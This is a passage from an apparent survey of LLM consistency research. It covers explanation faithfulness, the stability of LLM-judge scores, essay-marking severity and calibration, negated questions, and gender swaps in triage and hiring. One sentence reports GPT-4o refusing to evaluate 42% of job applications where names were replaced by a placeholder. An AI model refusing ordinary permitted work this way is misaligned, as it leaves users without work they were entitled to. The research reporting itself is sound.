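People gained far less. In a test where 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The judge's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time on these yes-or-no questions, so a gain for a model judge is weak evidence that people would benefit.

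Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested newer models on a larger scale. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs described two people or patients who differed in at most two details. Five models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

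$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it adds 10 of a possible 30 points, a normalized gain of 33%. Across the 18 models, explanations added 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

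An explanation can only help so much in predicting a model's answers, because the model may answer the same question differently from run to run. Mayne and colleagues used repeated runs to calculate the largest gain a perfect predictor could achieve. This limit was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 36% and 35%. Most of the shortfall from 100% is therefore due to something other than chance.

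They also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Models' own explanations contain some extra information about their behaviour, but most of the benefit comes from information that another model could supply.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. For 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5-mini predicted a model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first. Hong and Roth tested the models' own explanations as well as explanations built by changing parts of the passage to find which parts most influenced the answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

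| What the predictor saw | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The high figures for reasoning are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because much of the information in the reasoning was about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers, but it still added 18.2 on average for the other models' answers. In one example, the reasoning includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the second question is when that office was founded. A predictor needs to know almost nothing about the model to expect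 it not to answer.

In the January study, reasoning written before the answer was no more helpful than an explanation written afterwards. The difference in the June study probably comes from the task, since longer reasoning repeats more of a passage that both questions depend on. The two questions in each pair were also not near-identical, so the June study doesn't show how well explanations predict the effect of a small edit.

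### How large an edit should change the explanation?

A changed explanation is evidence of inconsistency only if the edit was too weak to justify the change. An unchanged explanation is suspicious only if the edit was strong enough to require a new one. In September 2026, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, proposed rating edits on a four-point scale:

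- 0: the edit doesn't interfere with the reasoning.
- 1: the meaning shifts slightly, but the reasoning still supports the same answer.
- 2: the edit clearly weakens, removes or reverses the support for an answer.
- 3: the edit shifts support to another of the listed answers.

An edit can change the meaning of a text a lot and still be weak. For example, calling bacon a vegetable instead of a meat makes no difference if the reasoning doesn't depend on what bacon is. An annotator rated the strength of 96 edits to questions and 96 edits to models' reasoning. These ratings had almost no correlation with the distance between the embeddings of the original and edited texts (−0.10 for questions and −0.06 for reasoning). Gemini 3 Flash rated the edits using the same criteria and some worked examples, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the annotator's for both kinds of edit. A second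 annotator rated a subset and mostly agreed with the first (a kappa of 0.86 for questions and 0.65 for reasoning). Their disagreements were often about levels 1 and 2.

Le and colleagues then used Gemini to rate edits from an earlier test, in which researchers had put a mistake into one step of a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. Gemini rated more than half of the edits 0 or 1. A model that kept its answer after such an edit may have responded correctly, rather than ignoring its own reasoning.

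They also measured how often four small models changed their answers at each level. Level 0 edits should not change any answers, but those to the question often changed more than 20%, while those to the reasoning changed almost none. At level 3, Llama 3 8B changed 84% of its answers to school science questions after an edit to the question, but only 29% after an edit to the reasoning. Each reasoning edit altered a single step, so the remaining steps may still have supported the original answer. Comparing one model's result on question edits with another's on reasoning edits is therefore misleading.

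The experiment measured changes in answers, but the scale could also help testers interpret changes in explanations. The proverb with three birds in the bush would probably rate 0 or 1, and the version that reverses the advice would probably rate at least 2.

### Passing one model's reasoning to another

Researchers can also test an explanation by giving it to a different model. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested five models that reason at length before answering. They used a separate model to remove any statement of the final answer from one model's reasoning, then inserted that reasoning where another model would normally write its own. On 100 medical calculations, sharing the reasoning raised the models' agreement from 25% to 66%. On a second test, in which models had to work out the rule behind some examples, combining several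 models' reasoning raised agreement from 54% to 62%.

The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. GPT-OSS 20B solved 43% of the medical problems with its own reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Reasoning from GPT-OSS 20B raised the smallest model's accuracy from 14% to 26%.

People may also prefer reasoning that leads models to agree. When 15 researchers rated how clear and easy to follow the reasoning was, their ratings tracked agreement between models more closely than they tracked accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered only four sources of reasoning.

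### Are steadier explanations truer?

Developers can train models to give more consistent explanations, with modest results so far. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, trained Llama 2 13B on sets of related questions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Claude 2 answered them consistently with an initial explanation. They measured consistency as the share of related questions on which the model's answer matched what its explanation implied. This share rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the question sets used for training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. On reworded questions from those seven sets, it rose from 73.7% to 77.1%, although it fell slightly on one set.

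The researchers give "all birds can fly so penguins can fly" as an example of a consistent training answer. The answer follows from the explanation but is false. Average accuracy on the seven new sets rose by about two points, though it fell on three of them. Improvements in consistency were almost uncorrelated with improvements in accuracy (0.001). When Llama generated its own training data, consistency improved but accuracy fell.

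Pal and colleagues found a similar split after training two small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Reasoning from the trained DeepSeek model led other models to agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. For a Llama model, agreement and accuracy both rose by about 20 points. *Self-CTRL* (2026) instead rewards explanations that help a judge predict the model's behaviour. Its example of an easily predicted policy is refusing a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb", which would be a bad policy even if the model explained it accurately.

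Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained models to base their explanations on the same words in the question as their answers. They ranked the words by their estimated influence on the answer and again by their estimated influence on the explanation, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For each question, they generated five explanations and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. On common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08, a 57% improvement but still almost no correlation. The same training barely changed the results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

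The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers estimate influence. Two standard methods ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but picking at random would give the same figures. Training with one method mostly did not improve the scores from another, so a higher score is weak evidence that an explanation has become more faithful.

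Higher scores did not go with correct answers either. Before training, the average correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.186 when its answer was right and 0.182 when it was wrong. In the 2024 study, the model was slightly more likely to be wrong when its explanation failed to predict its other answers. The correlation between consistency and correctness was 0.10 before training and 0.19 after. An inconsistent explanation is therefore a reason to check the answer, but consistency is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

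## Do a model's numerical scores stay the same?

Scores are easier to compare than explanations, but interpreting a score requires knowing its scale. Kim and colleagues reversed the scale for seven judges, making the lowest number the best score. All seven changed their assessments more often than when the original prompt was rerun. Other researchers found that scores also changed with the range of the scale, the wording of the rubric and the version of the model.

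### Reversing the scale

A reversed mark $s^r$ converts back to the usual direction by subtraction:

$$\tilde{s}^r = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s^r$$

On a scale of 1 to 10, for example, a reversed 3 becomes 8. Each judge marked every text three times at temperature 0, twice with the usual rubric and once with the reversed one. Flip agreement, $A_{\text{flip}}$, is the share of texts with the same mark under both rubrics after conversion. Floor agreement, $A_{\text{floor}}$, is the share with the same mark in both runs of the usual rubric. The deficit is the difference:

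$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

On SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 had similar flip agreement (0.808 and 0.819), but Gemma repeated its own marks more consistently (0.977 compared with 0.862). The deficit, which is the difference between these two measures calculated before rounding, is 0.169 for Gemma and 0.042 for gpt-5.4. Gemma ranks second of the seven judges by flip agreement and sixth by deficit.

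| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
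| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

The deficit is above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations. In 30 of them, it is above 0.02, the margin that Kim and colleagues allow for ordinary variation. Deficits are comparable only within a column, because MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale and the others use five points, and exact agreement is harder with more scores to choose from. The figures for gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4 are less certain, because only the four open models scored the full collections.

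The deficit doesn't measure how far the marks moved, because exact agreement treats a slip from 4 to 5 the same as a confusion of 1 with 5. It also exaggerates the difference between steady and unsteady judges. Suppose one judge always gives a text 4 on the usual scale and the equivalent of 5 on the reversed scale. Its deficit is 1. A second judge gives 4 in 60% of runs and 5 in 40%, and reversing the scale swaps those shares. Its average mark moves by 0.2, a fifth as far as the first judge's, but its deficit is only 0.04. So although Gemma's deficit is four times that of gpt-5.4, its marks may not have moved four times as far.

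Judges did better on criteria that they could check against a source. Six of the seven had their smallest SummEval deficit on consistency, which measures whether the original article supports the summary's claims. The same six had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance, which require an overall impression. The pattern has exceptions, such as safety on BiGGen-Bench, which was among the most affected criteria although its rubrics are fairly explicit.

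### Changing the range

Testers rarely reverse a scale, but they often have to choose between scales such as 1 to 5 and 0 to 100. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, a companion study by the same research group, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark identical answers on thirteen scales and converted every mark to a range of 0 to 100. Of the marks on the other scales, 14.2% differed from the mark on the 0 to 5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The share differing by more than 10 points was 19.9% on tasks that require judgement, such as writing, and 11.8% on mathematics, science and coding tasks with checkable answers.

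Some of the largest effects may come from converting the marks to a scale of 0 to 100. An average of 16.0% of marks differed by more than 10 points when the original scale was 6.0 to 7.0, but 81.5% did when it was 6.2 to 7.2. This may be because the judge tends to give round numbers. If it gives a perfect answer 7, the converted mark is 100 on the first scale but 80 on the second, although the assessment is the same. Chance probably contributes too. On one set of chat questions, 28.8% of marks given on a scale of 0.74 to 1.48 differed by more than 10 points in one experiment, compared with 13.8% in another.

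Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, found similar shifts in five newer models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The models rated the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments on 16 scales. The scales differed in whether they allowed decimals, how many points they had and whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and moved about 20% of texts to a different third of the scale, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". These figures include any variation that would have occurred if the same prompt had been repeated unchanged.

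Toxicity scores changed the most, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. On scales with negative numbers, the models appeared to treat the midpoint, 0, as "not toxic", and so put many more comments in the highest category. A detailed rubric barely affected how much the scores moved. Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities that range from absent to strong.

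### Severity

Teachers who agree on which essays are best can still disagree about what marks the essays deserve. A severe examiner marks the same work lower than others would, and a lenient one marks it higher. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured an LLM judge's severity as the average difference between its marks and human marks for the same essays.

The study covers 2,377 essays and 12 judges from four providers. Of the essays, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 are English essays from a public collection, each marked by two trained people. Every judge marked each Portuguese essay at least three times, and 11 of the 12 did the same for the English ones. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data.

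On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave marks 30 points above the human ones on average. The most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave marks 189 points below them, so the two differed by 219 points. Yet the correlation with human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so adding or subtracting the same amount from every mark doesn't affect it. Suppose these two judges were off by exactly their average on three essays:

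| Human mark | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 530 | 311 |
| 600 | 630 | 411 |
| 700 | 730 | 511 |

Both judges would have a correlation of 1 with the human marks. With a pass mark of 600, Llama would pass two of the essays, as the human examiner does, and Sonnet would pass none.

The human marks for the Portuguese essays came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual examiners, so it is unclear whether a judge is too harsh or the websites are too generous. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 219-point gap between judges. On the English essays, the average marks of the two trained people differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most severe and most lenient judges was 15% to 33%. The extremes among eleven judges will naturally be further apart than two people are, so Sunkavalli also compared standard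 deviations. The standard deviation for the judges was still 8 to 15 times that for the two people.

A judge's severity on one kind of essay doesn't reliably predict its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, but it was harsher than the trained examiners on all four sets of English essays. Asking for one overall mark on the Portuguese essays instead of five separate marks also changed how severe some judges were.

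Sunkavalli had 11 judges mark some of the essays again with a paraphrased rubric, then used Kendall's τ to compare the judges' order from harshest to most lenient under the two rubrics. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of judges in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English; the pre-registered standard was 0.8. If there were no ties, 3 of the 55 pairs changed order in Portuguese and 12 in English.

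The English result may be less serious than it sounds, because the paraphrase test apparently used the first English set. Nine of the 11 judges had differed by at most 7% of the scale on that set, so small shifts could easily reorder them. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges changed less, from 33% of the scale to 26%. Still, a school that chose a judge for its leniency under one wording couldn't rely on it to be as lenient under another.

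In all five comparisons, replacing a model with a newer version from the same provider changed the average Portuguese mark by more than chance would explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account during the study, so that model has no English marks.

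### What the essay audit did not find

Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would mark more or less severely without changing their agreement with human marks, so anyone monitoring agreement would miss the shift. But agreement changed in four of the five comparisons. The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between marks, so a change in severity can lower it directly. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25 while the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. The prediction would have held up better for someone who monitored only the correlation.

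A second prediction was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The correction made 16 pairs of judges swap places in the ranking, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029 in kappa, and chance could produce differences of up to 0.107. The test therefore rules out only large effects.

The third concerned halo, the tendency for a general impression of an essay to influence its separate marks for grammar, argument and so on. The planned comparison suggested slightly more halo in the judges than in trained people, but the two groups marked different essays using different rubrics. When Sunkavalli compared judges and people on the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human examiners. In a test of six cheaper judges, asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the halo.

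### Why repeating a score doesn't make it right

A natural response to unstable marks is to run the judge several times and take the average. Sunkavalli measures the stability of an average of $k$ marks with a statistic called dependability:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}$ is the variance due to real differences between essays, and $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$ is the variance between repeated marks for one essay. Typical values in the audit were about 14,000 and 1,900, which give a dependability of 0.88 for one mark and 0.96 for an average of three. Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.8 with one mark, and the other three needed two.

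The formula does not include a judge's severity, and averaging repeated marks does not correct it. If a judge marks 189 points too low on average, the average of a hundred marks will be about as low as a single one. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's average of three marks was further from the human marks than the two trained examiners' marks were from each other.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found a wider gap between stability and accuracy in two small models that run on a local computer. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each marked 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100, and nine people marked the same answers.

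| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same mark all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human mark | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from human mark, ignoring direction | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above human mark | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The judge that repeated its scores more often was also less accurate. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. The sizes of these errors are weak evidence about stronger judges, because both judges are old, small models and all the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

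Repeated scoring would probably not have corrected the high marks that models gave their own literal readings in the proverb test either.

### Averaging and calibration

Kim and colleagues propose averaging a score from the usual scale with a score from the reversed scale, converted to match. If the two scales bias scores in opposite directions, the errors partly cancel. The average agreed with human ratings better than a single score did in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly by small amounts. For Gemma on SummEval, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.394 to 0.408. On the three datasets where the task is to pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, and nine of those gains were clearly larger than chance would explain.

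Averaging any two marks reduces noise, however, so the fair comparison is with two marks from the same direction. Kim and colleagues made this comparison for the four open judges on all five collections. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both two usual marks and two reversed marks in any of the 20 combinations. Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench was 2.8 points higher with mixed directions than with two usual marks, but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed marks, so Gemma seems simply to have marked that collection better with the reversed scale. Averaging whole marks also produces half marks, which can break ties between two answers and so raise measured accuracy. Mixing directions does spare a tester from choosing one, but it requires two marks per answer instead of one.

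Calibration corrects for a judge's severity. A person marks a sample of essays, and the tester finds the average difference between the judge's marks and the person's, then subtracts it from all the judge's marks. Sunkavalli tested this on Portuguese essays outside the sample, measuring error as root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Calibration | Average error of the judges |
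|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| Average difference, 10 essays | 167 points |
| Average difference, 30 essays | 162 points |
| Average difference, 100 essays | 160 points |
| Straight-line adjustment, 100 essays | 154 points |

Calibrating on ten essays provides most of the benefit, but a large error remains. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores doesn't change how it ranks the essays, and with correlations of about 0.5, the judges often rank them differently from the human examiners. Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600 and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so more than a quarter of its results were still wrong by the human standard.

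The right correction may also depend on the essay's quality. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human mark for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Some of this pattern would appear even with unbiased judges, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that the examiner overrated. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one examiner's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other examiner's. The judges still scored weak essays more leniently than strong ones on two of the four sets, but the pattern was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth.

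Calibration is better at removing the jump between model versions. With 100 human-marked essays for each version, the false 133-point fall between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 shrank to 0.1 points on average, although a single calibration could be off by about 13 points either way. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. The fifth, a 19-point shift between Opus versions, took about 100 essays.

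### Predicting the verdict from the rubric

A rubric should specify what a judge looks for without determining the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric alone, without the answer being judged. The rubrics came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer met each criterion. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the two verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

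This alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If most answers leave out the exact dose of a drug, a classifier can learn that criteria about doses usually lead to a "no", even if the judge bases every verdict on the answer.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two tests with prompt pairs whose verdicts should differ. In the first test, another model wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. The judge accepted the satisfying answer and rejected the violating one in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It did the reverse in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right, so the judge's verdicts depended on the answers, but only weakly.

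The second test kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of pairs for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret here, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug neither recommends it nor warns against it. In 82% of the pairs from the first model, the judge marked the answer as meeting neither version. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but the study covers only one small judge model. They don't claim that the wording of the rubric caused its verdicts.

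### Asking for the wrong answers

Reversing the question can have an effect like reversing the scale. If a judge is asked which of five answers are correct, and then which are incorrect, its second list should contain exactly the answers it left out of the first. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to find the largest whole number $n$ for which $101 \times n^2$ is at most 10,000, from the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 chose 9, which is right, when asked for the correct answers, but it listed 9, 10 and 11 when asked for the incorrect ones, which implies that 7 and 8 are correct.

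The measure of inconsistency compares the set $D$ of answers the model calls correct with the set $R$ of answers it leaves out when listing the incorrect ones:

$$\text{inconsistency} = 1 - \frac{2\,|D \cap R|}{|D| + |R|}$$

In the example, $D$ contains only 9 and $R$ contains 7 and 8, so they share no answers and the inconsistency is 1. If the model had listed 7, 8 and 10 as incorrect, $R$ would contain 9 and 11, and the inconsistency would be 1/3. An incomplete list raises the inconsistency even when the model never labels the same answer both correct and incorrect.

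Average inconsistency over three sets of mathematical questions ranged from 40% for GPT-4 to 80% for Llama 3 8B. The weaker models' scores are partly due to failures to follow instructions, because the measure also penalises a model that gives no usable answer to either question. The averages barely changed when Ahn and Yin paraphrased the two questions or ran them five times. Chance could still be a cause, since a model that chose at random would also average about the same each time. Applying the same formula to two runs of the question about correct answers would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the reversal.

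Negation is probably part of the problem. Across the six models, inconsistency correlated at 0.67 with errors on a separate test of understanding negation. GPT-4 became more consistent when the prompt included the reasoning behind each option, and also when it included a reminder that the incorrect options are those other than the correct ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a question such as "Is it not correct that ...?" can invite a "yes", so the phrasing needs care.

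Small models still had this weakness in October 2026. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports how well Llama 3.1 8B separated right from wrong answers to school science questions, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.698 when asked whether an answer was correct and 0.528 when asked whether it was incorrect. An estimate based on its internal states fell only from 0.737 to 0.718. Those states seem to have still contained the information about which answers were right, but the model's replies to the negative question didn't reflect it.

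Ahn and Yin also used the two questions together, accepting an answer only if the model listed it as correct and did not list it as incorrect. On one set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy was 82.0% with this method and 79.5% with a majority vote over repeated answers. Llama 3 8B gained 0.4 points on the same problems, and its accuracy fell slightly on the other two sets.

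## What do swaps of gender, name, dialect and region reveal?

One changed answer shows only that a model is unstable, but changes that mostly go in the same direction across thousands of prompt pairs show that the model associates the swapped detail with the outcome. A stereotype is a belief that people hold about a group, so the tester has to compare this association with what people are known to believe to tell whether it is a stereotype. A model may follow a familiar stereotype, go against it, or do worse with one group's wording because that wording was rare in its training data.

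The gendered proverbs produced some striking individual answers, but there was no count of how many leaned in each direction. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include enough prompt pairs to make such a count.

### Emergency triage

Young and Matthews built their patient descriptions from emergency-room records at a Boston hospital. Each description gives the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs, medicines and an invented first name. Five models assigned every patient an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), at temperature 0. The researchers then swapped the sex and the name in 9,346 of the descriptions and asked the models again. In another version, they removed the name, age and sex. The second and third columns of figures are calculated from the ratios they report.

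| Model | Level changed after swap | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Level changed with identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Without the name, age and sex, the two prompts in a pair should be identical, so the last column is in effect a repeat-run baseline. The baseline is imperfect because removing information may make a prompt harder or easier to answer consistently. Young and Matthews treat any rate above 5% as more than chance, but three of the five models exceeded 5% even when the prompts should have been identical.

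DeepSeek shows the clearest gender bias, even though its flip rate was no higher than chance. When the swap changed the urgency level, the woman got the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man, and that ratio fell to 1.00 with identity removed. Gemini leaned the same way, with a ratio of 1.34. GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral showed no clear lean in either direction. Nemotron was mostly erratic, although its slight lean against men (1.8% of pairs) was about as large as Gemini's lean against women (1.7%).

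The lean against women was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 of these pairs and the man less urgent in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.8 to 1. This partly resembles a known failing in human care, where women with heart problems wait longer for assessment and get less thorough tests. The age patterns differ, however. Among heart-attack patients, women's excess mortality is greatest at younger ages, while Gemini's lean was absent under 45 and grew with age. This comparison is loose because Gemini's age figures cover every complaint, not just chest pain. Young and Matthews had also predicted a large gap for psychiatric complaints, but neither model had one.

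Extra tests changed the name and the stated sex separately to find out which was responsible. For DeepSeek, changing only the sex gave a ratio of 1.57, and replacing the name with another of the same sex gave 1.02, so the stated sex seems to matter more. For Gemini, changing only the sex altered 19.2% of levels, more than changing sex and name together, probably because the server differed. Gemini's main run used one commercial service and the extra tests used another. The extra tests produced only one new answer per case, so the comparison must have been between the two services. All three gave rates of 18% to 19%, whatever the edit. The separate repeat-run check, in which 2 of 499 cases changed, covered only Gemini on the second service, so it can't show how much chance affected the main run.

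### Job applications

Some hiring studies have found that models favour women, and others that they favour men. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found that models favoured women in a Japanese setting. They took 60 American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them to the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 women's and 12 men's first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored each version from 1 to 10 for two jobs.

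Female-named candidates scored 0.162 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.121 to 0.203. Relative to its variation, the effect was largest in GPT-4o. In Llama 3.3 70B, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

This preference for female names doesn't follow the usual stereotypes about work. Women hold about 11% of managerial posts in Japan, yet female names raised the scores for finance managers and doctors as well as for secretaries and nurses, and also raised the score for fit with Japanese workplace culture. One proposed explanation is that companies train their models to avoid discriminating against women and overcorrect. Hoffstedde and colleagues couldn't test this because they had only the finished models.

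Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the female advantage by 0.023 points, which could be chance. Replacing the names with a placeholder removed nearly all of the advantage, which was almost certain to happen because it made the male and female prompts identical. These identical prompts still got different scores in 17% of pairs at temperature 0, which provides a baseline. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the applications that contained the placeholder.

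The same two remedies had similar effects on the triage models. An instruction to ignore demographics left DeepSeek's ratio at 2.12, and it raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. Removing the patient's identity ended DeepSeek's lean but lowered its agreement with the hospital's triage levels, from a weighted kappa of 0.54 to 0.45. Part of that loss probably comes from removing age, which a triage nurse needs to know.

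In a much larger test, the results favoured men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. For each version, five models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by between $756 and $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between ethnic groups varied much more from model to model.

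The swap changed the candidate's description as well as gender. In one example, "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". An employer might reasonably expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the résumés and combined each name line (name, title and pronouns) with each set of descriptions. The table shows how much the male name line and the male-coded descriptions each added to the salary. An asterisk marks results that could be due to chance.

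| Model | Name line, recruiter | Descriptions, recruiter | Name line, senior expert | Descriptions, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | −0.19%* | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45%* | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47%* | +2.85% |

The descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the name line raised it in only four. So the stated gender has an effect, but it varies by model and role and is smaller than the headline gap.

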